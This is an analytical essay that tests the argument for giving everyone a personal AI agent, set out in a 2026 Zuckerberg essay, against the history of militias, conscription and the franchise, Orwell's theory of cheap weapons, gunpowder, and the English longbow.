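# Citizen militias, armed populations and private armies as precedents for giving everyone a personal AI agent

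## The argument from armed citizens to personal AI agents

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, on that person's instructions. Several writers, and at least one large technology company, want everyone to have a powerful one, so that no government, company or AI system can dominate everyone else. The proposal resembles an old political idea that a people stays free as long as its ordinary members have arms and know how to use them. History has many examples of armed peoples, from citizen militias to armed clans and frontier settlers. These examples support the proposal only if arms helped keep those peoples free, and only if AI agents could do the same.

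The best-known advocate is Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, he calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He is most concerned with who will have superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability. He would give each person an agent aligned with that person's goals and let the agents "check and compete with each other", much as people do in an economy. The conventional hope, as he describes it, is to build one benevolent system aligned with humanity's goals. Zuckerberg thinks this cannot work, because people want incompatible things and any single system would have to rank some people's values above others'.

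Zuckerberg's main example is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he expects that justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side often has far more skill and money. He reasons the same way about computer security and business. A single person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, everyone could repair their own systems. One business with superintelligence would crush its competitors, while a market full of such businesses would thrive.

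These examples work in different ways. Two brilliant lawyers balance each other because a judge listens to both and the state enforces the verdict. Rival businesses balance each other because customers can choose between them and the law forbids the loser to destroy the winner's property. Computer security is different because an attacker may be anonymous or in another country, and the outcome depends on whether defenders with AI can close holes as fast as attackers with AI find them. The lawyer example is probably the most persuasive, but it also depends most on a working state. Believers in an armed citizenry were thinking of a harder case, in which the state itself is the opponent.

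### What the essay promises and what it holds back

The agents that Zuckerberg describes would work around the clock on their users' health, careers and finances. They would have a private mode in which even Meta could not read what a user told them. Billions of people would get a free version. Those who wanted more compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems) would bid for it in an auction, so some agents would have much more of it than others.

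Zuckerberg observes that the police and the military already have more weapons than the public, and he wants society's defenders always to have more AI too, including more compute and in some cases better models. He also wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems before the public release. Yet he counts government tyranny among the dangers and wants the overall balance to favour individuals. He acknowledges this tension and hopes that close cooperation between companies and government will ease it. Apart from private modes and wide access, he names little that would stop a government from using its advantage against its own citizens.

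He makes two further concessions. First, he admits that there are "few historical precedents" for judging the risk of biological weapons, and he would rely on controls over physical materials and faster development of cures. Second, he writes that AI that improves itself could in theory get a hundred or more times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, so that one laboratory with a fraction of the world's compute might outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while still devoting most of it to their users' goals.

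That remedy puts the balance of power in the hands of a few firms. Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's compute. Zuckerberg says that no one person, himself included, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models. But this check is internal to Meta, and its users have no part in it.

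Other writers have described in more detail what an agent might do for a citizen. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, imagines a direct democracy in which each citizen's agent votes on every bill according to the citizen's views, and the citizen can step in at any point. The delegate (another term for a personal AI agent) in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* has more modest tasks, such as following school board meetings, claiming unclaimed benefits and monitoring elected representatives. The essay also raises the question of whom the delegate would obey if its principal, the person it acts for, told it to file a complaint against the company whose model it runs on.

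An open-weight model removes part of this difficulty. Anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the maker's permission, so the maker cannot alter that copy remotely. The user can also remove the maker's safeguards. Zuckerberg says that Meta will soon release some open models again, but most of what he offers is access to a service on Meta's computers. The old argument was about citizens possessing arms, and access to a service is much less than possession.

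### The comparison with guns

Zuckerberg appeals to democratic institutions and competitive markets, and does not compare AI agents to guns. His one historical claim about concentrated power is that trusting an absolute ruler to be benevolent has turned out badly. That is a reason to fear concentrated power, but it does not show which kind of distribution works.

Dylan Dean compared AI to guns in *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* (September 2023). He argued that guns are safest in many hands, because the best answer to an armed attacker is another armed person, whereas nuclear weapons are safest in a few, because neither side can stop the other's missiles in time. He also compared a second AI system to a lawyer, three years before Zuckerberg used the analogy. A defendant without legal training is at a severe disadvantage until counsel steps in, and Dean argued that a second AI system could help the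 public in the same way.

In July 2026, Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter *OSD 384* argued that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, is a better model for AI than the First, which protects speech. It reasoned that defenders of gun rights never had to pretend that guns were harmless. They accept that the technology is dangerous and still want many people to have it, trusting the good effects to counteract the bad.

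David Wroe (2026) used the same comparison against Zuckerberg's case in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*. He likened an earlier newspaper version of the case to the slogan that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. Naam (2026) favours wide distribution without mentioning guns, and argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that concentrated power is the greatest risk AI poses.

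Gun-rights advocates and their critics often argue about different effects of guns. Advocates talk mainly about the rulers and criminals an armed public deters, and critics about the people killed with guns. Both could be right, since an armed population might be hard to tyrannise and also dangerous to its own members or its neighbours. The historical cases need to be sorted with both effects in mind.

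### The premises

None of these writers sets out the argument from history step by step, though Dean comes close. Written out, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Widely held force checked rulers.
2. The check lasted, or it failed for reasons that we can name.
3. AI agents resemble arms in the respects that mattered.
4. So giving everyone an AI agent would protect liberty.

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that whatever made the check fail in the past would not make it fail again. If part-time soldiers lost to professionals because professionals drilled every day, for example, knowing this helps the argument only if AI agents do not have the same weakness or someone can correct it. Advocates of the argument rarely state the premise, and it may well be the hardest to defend.

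Each step also needs its own kind of evidence. The claim that widely held force checked rulers is about cause and effect in history. It is best tested by cases in which a ruler came to need armed commoners and soon afterwards conceded something to them, such as a vote or a say over taxes, while comparable rulers without that need conceded nothing. A correlation between arms and freedom is much weaker evidence, because rulers tend to arm people they already trust, and people may keep their weapons because they are already free. The price of weapons also matters if George Orwell was right that cheap weapons favour ordinary people.

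Finding out whether armed citizens remained a check on power requires following institutions over generations, through statutes, army budgets and the outcomes of battles. Failures are as informative as successes if the records show who took the weapons away or made them useless, and how.

History can suggest which features of arms were important. Perhaps it mattered that they were cheap, that owners kept them at home, or that the man holding one could refuse to fire it. History alone cannot establish that AI agents share those features. That depends on technology and ownership, including who can switch an agent off or secretly change its instructions, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Experiments can settle some of these questions, but the lawyer example cannot, since it is a thought experiment about a system nobody has built.

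The conclusion concerns only liberty. Someone could accept it and still oppose giving everyone an agent because people might use their agents to harm each other. The relevant evidence on that risk is the history of armed neighbours and armed settlers.

### The state's monopoly and the three senses of "distributed force"

Discussions of who holds force usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state, in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), as a human community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Weber accepted that others use force too, and that the state normally works by other means, but he held that everyone else's right to use force comes from the state's permission. The monopoly is therefore compatible with a farmer owning a licensed shotgun, but not with a nobleman making war on his neighbour by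 his own authority. By this test Zuckerberg's proposal is quite conservative, since he would leave the government in charge of enforcing the law and better equipped than anyone else to do so.

Weber also described how states gained this monopoly. Under feudalism, a vassal held land from an overlord in return for service. He brought his own equipment and provisions to war, as did his own vassals, and the overlord's power rested on their personal loyalty. Princes therefore tried to build armies that they fed and equipped from their own storehouses, and they gradually dispossessed everyone who held the means of war independently. Weber compared this to the way capitalist firms displaced independent producers. By the end, no official owned the "tools, and war machines he controls". This transfer of force from many independent holders to one or a few is consolidation.

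Weber believed that rulers had consolidated control of armed force, with varying success, in every country on earth. If that is even roughly true, anyone who claims that widely held force was a lasting check on rulers has many cases to explain. But Weber was giving a lecture, and he described a general pattern without presenting evidence for each country. The pattern could also hide exceptions, or long periods in which widely held force restrained rulers before they took control of it.

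A militia is a force of part-time soldiers from the ordinary population, who often bring their own arms. A standing army is a permanent force of paid, full-time soldiers under central command. A retainer is a man who owes armed service to a lord rather than directly to the crown, in return for pay, land or livery (the lord's badge or uniform).

The phrase "distributed force" covers at least three arrangements. In one, many people own weapons, but they need not train together and no officer commands them. The United States today is an example. In a survey that Open Source Defense quotes, 29.8 per cent of respondents carried a concealed gun at least occasionally, up from 24.3 per cent in December 2024.

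In another arrangement, many people serve but the state controls their weapons. During the First World War, the European powers conscripted millions of men, so a large share of the male population fought, but they carried state-owned rifles and followed the orders of the state's officers. Any power these men had over their governments came from the governments' need for them.

Force can also be distributed among many separate organisations that command troops, as it was among Weber's feudal vassals. Several vassals together could defy a king, but this gave a peasant on a vassal's land no say in the matter. For him, a balance of power among lords might mean only that more people could give him orders.

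Zuckerberg moves between these senses. He seems to mean widespread ownership when he promises everyone an agent. He means separate commands when he adds that several leading laboratories, whose models have different outlooks, could check one another. In that case the laboratories correspond to the vassals. Mass service has no obvious counterpart in his essay. A person whose agent runs on a company's computers is in some ways like a conscript with a government rifle, since neither owns what they use, but the government could not fire the rifle without the conscript.

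## How dependence on soldiers won political rights

A ruler at war needs many people to fight for him, and anyone he needs can ask for something in return. His subjects can stay at home, desert, fight half-heartedly or turn on him. If he cannot hire or force others to take their place, he has to offer them something. Rulers have offered pay, land, pensions, equality before the law and the vote.

A simple inequality shows when he has reason to give way. Let C be what the concession costs him, L the value of the service or domestic peace that he would lose if people refused, and p the probability that they will refuse unless he concedes. He gains by conceding when

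C < p × L

The right-hand side can be small even when a ruler needs a large army. A king who can hire foreign mercenaries loses little more than their wages when his own peasants stay at home, so L is small. If his subjects cannot coordinate and deserters face execution, p is small too. But *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) argues that a mass army is effective only if its conscripts are willing to put effort into fighting, and threats are probably better at getting men into the army than at making them fight hard.

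Taxpayers, like soldiers, can win political rights when rulers depend on them. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) treats conscription as a tax paid in labour. Rulers seem less likely to grant rights when they have other sources of income. Elites who lived off mines, slave plantations or the spoils of war had much less need of public consent, according to *Scale raises the ceiling but fiscal foundations determine whether autocracy or democracy* (Independent Media Institute, 2026).

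### Why a temporary threat can win a permanent vote

A ruler in trouble would usually prefer to pay a bonus or cut a tax, because he can withdraw either once the danger has passed, while the vote is much harder to take back. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain why an elite might grant the vote anyway. People know that the elite could later withdraw these concessions, so they don't fully trust its promises and may prefer to revolt while they have the chance. Once they have the vote, they set the taxes themselves and no longer depend on the elite's goodwill.

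Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority. Each year has a probability q of being dangerous, meaning that a revolution would pay. The elite can redistribute income in dangerous years only, or extend the franchise for good. Let G be what the poor gain from a year of full redistribution, and β the weight they give to next year compared with this one. Seen from a dangerous year, the gains to the poor are

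- from the vote: G / (1 − β)
- from redistribution in dangerous years only: G + βqG / (1 − β)

Suppose that G is 10, β is 0.9 and a revolution would be worth 60 to the poor. The vote is then worth 100. If dangerous years are rare (q = 0.1), occasional redistribution is worth only 19, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If dangerous years are common (q = 0.9), redistribution is worth 91, and the poor can accept it because the elite will nearly always have a reason to keep paying.

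A well-organised opposition that poses a constant threat may therefore be less likely to win the right to vote than one that will soon stop being a threat. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, created a welfare state instead of extending the vote. The example doesn't fit well, because all German men over 25 could already vote for the national parliament from 1871, although the government did not answer to it.

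The original result had a single threshold between frequent and rare threats. Acemoglu and Robinson revised that result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). In the example above, the outcome in the middle range is certainly less clear-cut. If q is 0.3, the poor might accept redistribution now and wait until the next crisis for the vote.

In this model, the poor have leverage only because they can revolt, not because anyone needs them as soldiers. That fits Britain, which extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without conscripting anyone. The commitment problem is just as serious for soldiers, because their leverage may end with the war.

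### Measuring participation

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the number of people who serve in the military divided by the total population. He expected a high ratio to reduce inequality because he thought all power rested finally on "the ability to compel through the use or the threat of violence" (quoted in History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski*, 2005).

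Figures in *Drafting restraint* (Margulies, 2024) allow a rough estimate of the share of the population that served in two countries that used conscription. Denmark's army has about 8,400 regular soldiers, and each intake of conscripts adds about half as many again. That makes about 12,600 soldiers in a population of some 5.8 million, or 0.2 per cent, not counting the navy and air force. In the United States, more than 11 million people of draft age served between August 1964 and March 1973. That was about 5.5 per cent of some 200 million Americans over the whole period, and less at any one time. We therefore can't infer much from conscription alone about how many people a government depends on.

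Even a very high ratio can be misleading. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) put Sweden's at 19 per cent in 1632, but many of the soldiers were foreigners. Among the great powers they studied, the wartime average rose from 1.7 per cent in the nineteenth century to 3.4 per cent in the twentieth, which they attribute mainly to railways.

Andreski added two more variables, cohesion (how firmly a society or its armed force holds together) and subordination (how far its members obey a single authority). Tribesmen who all fight but take orders from no one have high participation and low subordination. A modern conscript army is high in both, and its officers may be able to use it against the population it came from. Andreski did not think mass service always reduced inequality. He expected armies of this kind to become the norm and inequality to grow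 with them.

The same service has also earned different groups very different rewards. Levy (2012), in *Rewarding Sacrifice*, describes an "exchange rate" between sacrifice and rights. He proposes, as hypotheses for others to test, that the rate improves when participation is high, people feel the country is threatened, and they regard soldiering as a citizen's duty.

### Horsemen, hoplites and rowers

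The theory is at least as old as the fifth century BC. Onorato and colleagues trace it to a pamphlet on the Athenian constitution by an unknown author, now known as Pseudo-Xenophon. He disliked democracy, but he thought that because the common people of Athens rowed the ships that made the city strong, it was fair for them to have more power than the rich.

Aristotle generalised the point in the *Politics*. Where the land suited cavalry, he expected a strong oligarchy, since only the rich could keep horses. Heavy infantry also favoured oligarchy, though a broader one, because soldiers had to be able to afford armour. Light troops and navies drew on the poor and favoured democracy. He thought Greek history had followed this pattern, with horsemen ruling after the early kings and more people gaining a share in government as cities grew and their heavy infantry became stronger.

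Modern historians developed this passage into the theory of a "hoplite revolution". A hoplite was a heavy infantryman who fought in close formation and supplied his own shield and spear. According to the theory, farmers of middling wealth became indispensable in the seventh century BC and used their new importance to break the aristocracy's hold on office.

Anthony Snodgrass objected in the 1960s that the Greeks had adopted the equipment piece by piece, and that the first to wear it were probably aristocrats, who had no reason to revolt. Hans van Wees later argued that the close formation took its classical shape long after the supposed revolution. Evidence for the earlier period is also thin. Raaflaub, in *Archaic and Classical Greece*, infers from Homer and other traces that warfare then consisted of raids by small bands under local leaders. Aristotle wrote some three centuries after the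 events, so his account cannot settle the matter.

The evidence is better for the rowers of Athens. The city built a large fleet in the 480s BC and used it to defeat the Persians at Salamis. Each warship needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens. In the following decades the Athenians stripped the old aristocratic council of most of its powers and began to pay jurors, so that poor men could afford to serve. But Cleisthenes had laid the foundations of the democracy in 508 BC, a generation before the fleet was built, so the navy at most widened an existing democracy. Foreigners and slaves also rowed, but they did not receive the vote.

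The clearest test came in 411 BC, when oligarchs seized power in Athens while the fleet was at the island of Samos. The men of the fleet refused to recognise the new government and chose their own generals, and Athens could not continue the war without them. The oligarchs fell within months, partly because of their own quarrels and a naval defeat, and full democracy returned the next year.

It is harder to show that Greek cities in general traded rights for service. In *Military commitments and political bargaining in ancient Greece*, Scheidel (2005) finds several cases in which political and military mobilisation went together. But after comparing Greece with other societies, he suggests that the number of men a state mobilised may have depended more on what type of state it was than on whether it was democratic.

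### The vote and the world wars

Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and a 1918 Act abolished the property requirement for male voters. The Act suspended the votes of many conscientious objectors for five years, which suggests that Parliament connected voting with service. The Act also gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property test. Ingesson and colleagues attribute this to women's support for the war, but the age limit excluded many of the young women who had worked in the munitions factories.

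Canada's Military Voters Act of 1917 gave the vote to everyone in the armed forces, including nurses, soldiers under 21 and Indigenous soldiers. Ingesson and colleagues count this as a clear exchange of rights for service. But the government was about to fight an election over conscription and had good reason to expect soldiers' support, so it may have wanted their votes as much as their service.

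Other countries fit the bargain less well. Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden stayed neutral in the First World War and still extended the vote between 1915 and 1921. French women contributed to the war effort, but the Senate refused them the vote in 1922, and they did not get it until 1944. In the United States, as Levy notes, African Americans tried to use their service in the Second World War to gain rights. Congress did not pass the Voting Rights Act until 1965.

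Individual cases can support almost any view, so Ingesson and colleagues tested the idea statistically. They examined every year from 1817 to 2000 in which a country in their data had not yet given all men the vote, a total of 1,371 country-years with 47 extensions of the male franchise to new social classes. Their logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, controlled for income, urbanisation, economic growth, rural inequality and revenue from oil and minerals.

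| Situation | Estimated chance of extending the male franchise in a given year |
|---|---|
| No conscription, at peace or at war | About 1.5% |
| Conscription, at peace | 2.3% |
| Conscription, at war | 11.9% |

If the yearly chances were independent, a country with conscripts would have about a 40 per cent chance of extending the franchise during a four-year war, compared with 6 per cent for a country without them. In peacetime, the difference between countries with and without conscripts is not statistically significant.

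The study also tried to separate two possible motives for expanding political rights. If governments were compensating soldiers for their sacrifice, they would likely have extended the male vote in particular, and mostly during wars. If governments feared armed revolt, they would likely have made wider democratic reforms, mostly just after wars, when soldiers were coming home. The results fit compensation better, since conscription had no detectable effect on women's suffrage or on transitions to full democracy, even just after wars.

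I don't think fear of revolt has been refuted as a motive, because 47 events is a small sample and a government may give soldiers the vote partly to keep them loyal. Vesperoni's *Democracy and International Conflict* proposes another motive. Poorer voters pay less of the tax bill for weapons, so an elite that lets them decide on military spending may gain an advantage over its foreign rivals.

Winning the vote did not give conscripts control over the army. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to suffer coups than other democracies. Argentina had conscription during its coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976. Margulies, who studied 177 states between 1816 and 2011, also found no sign that conscription made them less likely to start conflicts.

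### Great armies without democracy

Prussia made military service universal in 1814, during its struggle against Napoleon. In May 1815, with Napoleon back in power in France, King Frederick William III promised his subjects a representative assembly. Napoleon lost at Waterloo the next month, and the king died in 1840 without keeping his promise. This is almost exactly the problem Acemoglu and Robinson describe, in which rulers promise reform under threat and can break the promise once the threat has passed. Prussians got a parliament only after the revolution of 1848, and from 1849 to 1918 the electoral system weighted votes by the tax each man paid.

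Russian tsars conscripted serfs from the time of Peter the Great and made all men liable for service in 1874, but Russia had no elected national parliament until 1906. Nicholas II conceded one after defeat by Japan, mass strikes and mutinies. In 1907, when the danger had receded, he took back much of the vote by changing the electoral law in favour of landowners, which Acemoglu and Robinson assume nobody can do. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds and brought down the monarchy. A freely elected assembly followed, but the Bolsheviks dissolved it after a single day.

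Prussian and Russian rulers needed soldiers as much as other rulers did, but they could get them by bargaining with a much smaller group. In 1653 the nobles of Brandenburg, the core of the later Prussian state, granted their ruler money for an army. In return, he confirmed their authority over the peasants, which restricted the peasants' freedom.

Brian Downing's *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992) centres on the argument that a ruler's heavy dependence on the population's resources could destroy its rights, the reverse of the usual theory. Medieval Europe already had assemblies, local self-government and some rule of law. When armies became larger and more expensive in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, rulers who had to extract men and money from their own populations, as in Prussia and France, swept these institutions aside. The institutions survived where a country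 could avoid that pressure. England was protected by the sea, the Dutch had commercial wealth, and Sweden supported its armies partly from the lands where they fought.

Dincecco and Wang (2017), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development over the Long Run*, explain a similar divergence between Europe and China. They count more than 850 major land conflicts in Europe between 1000 and 1799 and about 1,470 in China, so a lack of war cannot explain China's lack of representative government. But Europe averaged nearly 85 sovereign states in this period, while China averaged 1.5. A rich European who disliked his ruler's taxes could move to a neighbouring state, and the ruler, with enemies on several sides, could not risk losing him. The Chinese emperor's taxpayers had few places to go, and his main foreign enemy came from one direction, the steppe.

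The comparison involves only two regions, which differed in many other ways, and it concerns elite taxpayers, who bargained for themselves. Still, it counts against the idea that revolt by itself wins rights. Roughly 440 of the Chinese conflicts, about 30 per cent, were mass revolts, yet China did not develop a parliament. Putting down rebellions may even have strengthened the emperor's means of coercion.

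John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth combine the two kinds of bargain in *Forged Through Fire* (2016). They argue that ordinary people gained political rights when rulers could not win wars without their manpower, and that for much of European history rulers could win with nobles or hired troops instead. Where a state needed money as well as men, the wealthy could demand protection for their property while the soldiers demanded votes. This explains both Athens and early modern absolutism better than a general claim that war promotes democracy. It is also quite hard to refute, because if a ruler conceded nothing, one can always say that he did not need his people enough.

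### Being needed and owning a weapon

Greek hoplites both owned their arms and were needed, so their case does not show which of the two won them political rights. The Athenian rowers are a clearer case because they owned little more than their seat cushions. British conscripts carried government rifles, and the European taxpayers in Dincecco and Wang's account needed no weapons. All these groups had something the ruler could not easily get elsewhere. Many Chinese rebels had weapons but won no representation with them.

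In the inequality, being needed raises L, the ruler's loss if people refuse. A weapon mainly raises p, by making refusal safer and revolt more believable. The crews of the fleet at Samos had this advantage without legally owning their ships, because they had the ships with them, far from Athens, and could act together. A farmer who owns a musket but lives alone may be in a weaker position than a conscript whose whole regiment is ready to mutiny.

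Soldiers' leverage therefore seems to have come mostly from being needed, though their arms helped. It was also short-lived. The Prussians of 1815 had lost most of their leverage within weeks of the king's promise, and they had no parliament through which to hold him to it.

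## Cheap weapons, costly weapons and the effect of gunpowder

Weapons partly determine how many soldiers a ruler needs and how well his subjects could fight him. George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (Tribune, October 1945) that, as a general rule, an age tends towards despotism if its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but if the weapon is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

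Orwell thought the flintlock musket made the American and French revolutions possible because it worked fairly well and people could make it almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but it was cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and Tibetans could fight for their independence. After that, he believed, every military advance favoured the state. By his count, five countries could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. He thought an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have brought back barbarism or ended the centralised police state. Since only three or four countries could build one, he expected a few super-states to rule their peoples more or less permanently.

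He admitted that there would be exceptions, and added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". This proviso is sensible, but it could make the rule impossible to disprove, because whenever a cheap weapon failed to free anyone, one could say there must have been an answer. The rule is testable only if we can say what the answer was and who could afford it.

Orwell gave examples of his rule but did not test it. Ancient Athens fits the rule poorly. Its dominant weapon was a warship that only a city or a very rich man could pay for, yet the poor citizens who rowed it gained power. The rule also did badly as a forecast, since far more countries were democracies in 2000 than in 1945, even though bombers and missiles had become more expensive. It still has appeal, and cheap drones and 3D-printed guns have given it new supporters.

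### From siege cannon to the musket

Gunpowder is the best test of the rule because it produced both very expensive weapons and fairly cheap ones. The expensive ones mattered first. A medieval lord with a stone castle and a small garrison could defy a king for months, since besiegers usually had to starve him out. In the fifteenth century, cannon became good enough to break castle walls. Clifford Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, calls this the "Artillery Revolution", because it ended the long superiority of the defence in sieges. By 1449–50, according to *Guns and Goddams*, the French were using siege and field artillery to drive the English out of Normandy.

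A siege train needed gunfounders, powder, trained gunners and hundreds of draught animals. Kings and a few great princes and rich cities could pay for this, but an ordinary lord could not. Cannon therefore helped kings to absorb the private forces of their nobles, so the evidence so far fits Orwell's rule well.

In the early sixteenth century, Italian engineers responded to the cannon by replacing high stone walls with low, thick ramparts that absorbed shot, and by adding angled bastions from which defenders could fire along every stretch of wall. Attackers now had to surround a fortress and wait. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* explains that this took larger armies, kept together for longer, and that wars turned into strings of sieges that could last for years without a clear result.

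These fortresses cost so much that they could ruin the people they were meant to protect. Siena began an ambitious set of fortifications in 1553, had too little money left for soldiers, and surrendered in 1555. But the Dutch towns that rebelled against Spain could pay for modern walls out of trade, and they held out behind them long enough to found a republic. The fortresses favoured whoever could raise the money, and in the Netherlands they protected a government of merchants against a king.

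The infantry's weapons were much cheaper. The matchlock musket, fired by a smouldering cord, was simple enough for village blacksmiths to make, as Philip Hoffman (2011) notes in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*. Flintlocks took more skill to make, which weakens Orwell's use of the flintlock as an example of a gun that people could make anywhere.

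Hoffman also measured how the cost of weapons changed, using prices from England, France and Germany. A musket might get cheaper because iron or labour did, so he had to separate this from real improvements in manufacture. In simplified form, his equation is

ln(p/w) = a − bt + s₁ ln(w₁/w) + s₂ ln(w₂/w) + … + u

Here p is the price of the weapon, w is a skilled worker's wage, w₁ and w₂ are the prices of inputs such as iron and wood, s₁ and s₂ are their shares of the cost, t is time and u is an error term. The number b is the yearly growth in productivity. If b were 0.01, a musket's price relative to wages would halve in about 70 years with the relative prices of materials unchanged. Hoffman found rapid and sustained productivity growth well before the industrial revolution. He thinks his method probably understates the military gains, since it leaves out better training and tactics.

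Cheaper guns helped rulers at least as much as rebels, because a ruler can buy cheap weapons as easily as his subjects can, and in far greater numbers. Suppliers such as Maximilien Titon bought muskets from small workshops for the French crown and delivered some 600,000 flintlocks in the 1690s alone.

A single musketeer was also not very dangerous, because he took so long to reload. Commanders therefore lined men up in rows, and each row fired while the others reloaded. The men had to practise until they could do this under fire, and someone had to feed and pay them in the meantime. Japanese armies worked out this method some 20 years before Europeans, and Japan's rulers later restricted firearms anyway. In Europe the musket was cheap, but a regiment that could use it well was expensive, so the regiment is the right comparison for Orwell's tanks and battleships.

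Popular revolts with muskets sometimes succeeded, though rarely with muskets alone. The American militiamen who fought at Lexington in 1775 owned many of their guns, but in the first years of the war the rebels got most of their gunpowder from abroad, much of it from France. At Yorktown in 1781, French troops, siege guns and warships helped the rebels trap a British army. The Parisians who attacked the Bastille in July 1789 had just seized about 30,000 muskets from a royal store, and the fortress surrendered after mutinous soldiers joined them with cannon. In 1795, armed insurgents in Paris faced soldiers who stayed loyal to the government, and Napoleon Bonaparte used cannon to end the rising in a day.

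The insurgents had similar weapons in 1789 and 1795, but the army was willing to fight them only in 1795. Muskets probably made both risings possible, but they do not explain why only the first succeeded.

### The military revolution debate

Historians have argued since 1955 about whether changes in warfare created the modern state. Michael Roberts began the debate with a lecture on what he called the "military revolution" of 1560 to 1660. He argued that lines of drilled musketeers, which Maurice of Nassau developed in the Netherlands and Gustavus Adolphus in Sweden, led to much larger armies, which greatly increased the effect of war on society. Governments had to find the men and money for these armies. Geoffrey Parker extended the period to 1500–1800 and put more weight on the new fortresses and the large armies needed to besiege them.

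Rogers thinks both men start their accounts too late. He places an "Infantry Revolution", followed by an artillery revolution, in the Hundred Years' War of 1337–1453. He borrows the idea of punctuated equilibrium from biology, in which short bursts of change interrupt long periods of stability, and sees each revolution as an attempt to correct an imbalance created by the previous one. If he is right, Orwell's proviso matters more than his rule, because someone usually finds an answer to a dominant weapon, and the people who can afford the answer may not be the people who had the weapon.

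John Lynn challenged Parker's explanation for the growth of armies. The French forces that conducted sieges grew little between the fifteenth century and the early eighteenth, so the new fortresses cannot explain why the whole French army grew so much. Lynn pointed instead to increases in wealth and population. Jeremy Black questioned the direction of cause and effect, arguing that rulers could afford larger armies after 1660 because they had already made peace with their elites. A reviewer of *The Military Revolution Debate*, a collection that Rogers edited, complained of contributors' "annoying habit of devising special revolutions" to suit their own interests.

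The debate matters here because Roberts's drilled musketeers were mostly commoners. If gunpowder spread military power more widely, a larger share of the population should have been fighting. Figures that Onorato and colleagues collected for the great powers suggest that the share did not grow.

| Century | Average army in wartime | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth | 95,000 | 1.8% |
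| Eighteenth | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| Nineteenth | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| Twentieth | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew about fivefold between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, but the share of people serving hardly changed because the populations of the countries in the sample also grew about fivefold. The countries included in the sample changed as powers rose and fell.

Whether gunpowder strengthened kings therefore depends on the period. Between about 1420 and 1500 it clearly did, because kings had cannon that could break their nobles' castles. In the sixteenth century the new fortresses made it harder for kings to conquer one another and helped some rich towns to resist them. From 1560 to 1789 the musket gave commoners a larger part in battle but no more control over armies. Monarchs usually had that control, although in Britain and the Netherlands it passed largely to assemblies of the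 propertied. Muskets did not help to bring down governments on a scale that fits Orwell's account until after 1775. By then they had been the main infantry weapon for more than a century, including the whole reign of Louis XIV, so a cheap dominant weapon was not enough to start those revolutions, though it may have been necessary for them.

### Why only England relied on the longbow

The longbow is a purer example of a democratic weapon than the musket. It was cheap, needed no powder, and was very effective for about a century. At Halidon Hill in 1333, an English army of 8,000 faced about 15,000 Scots. English archers on the flanks shot at the Scots as they climbed, and thousands of them died. *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, by Douglas Allen and Peter Leeson (2015), gives the English losses as 14 men. Similar victories followed until 1428. Yet France and Scotland, which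 suffered most from the longbow, continued to rely on the crossbow.

Allen and Leeson explain this by the politics of the three kingdoms. A longbowman needed years of practice, so a king who wanted an army of them had to encourage much of the population to train. He could not take the skill back, and anyone could make a bow cheaply, so a nobleman who wanted the throne could recruit the king's own archers against him. The crossbow was harder to make and took little practice, so a king could hire a few thousand crossbowmen without teaching his subjects to fight.

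One can write the king's choice as an inequality. Let W be what he gains in foreign wars by adopting the longbow, r the increase in his risk of being overthrown, and T the value he puts on his throne. He adopts the longbow when

W > r × T

Suppose that W is 10 and T is 100. If the longbow raises a secure king's risk by 2 percentage points, he gives up 2 to gain 10 and should adopt it. If it raises an insecure king's risk by 20 points, he would give up 20 for the same gain, so he should reject it and accept losing some battles. Allen and Leeson argue that only England was stable enough for the longbow to be worth the risk. To support this, they compare political stability, reliance on missile weapons and wealth across countries and over time.

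In this theory, kings fear ambitious nobles backed by archers more than they fear the archers themselves. This differs considerably from Orwell's account of the longbow. The longbow also did little for the political rights of English commoners. In 1381 rebels entered London, killed the chancellor and made the young Richard II promise to abolish serfdom, but he withdrew the promise within weeks. In 1429, when the longbow was still dominant, Parliament took the county vote away from anyone whose freehold was worth less than 40 shillings a year.

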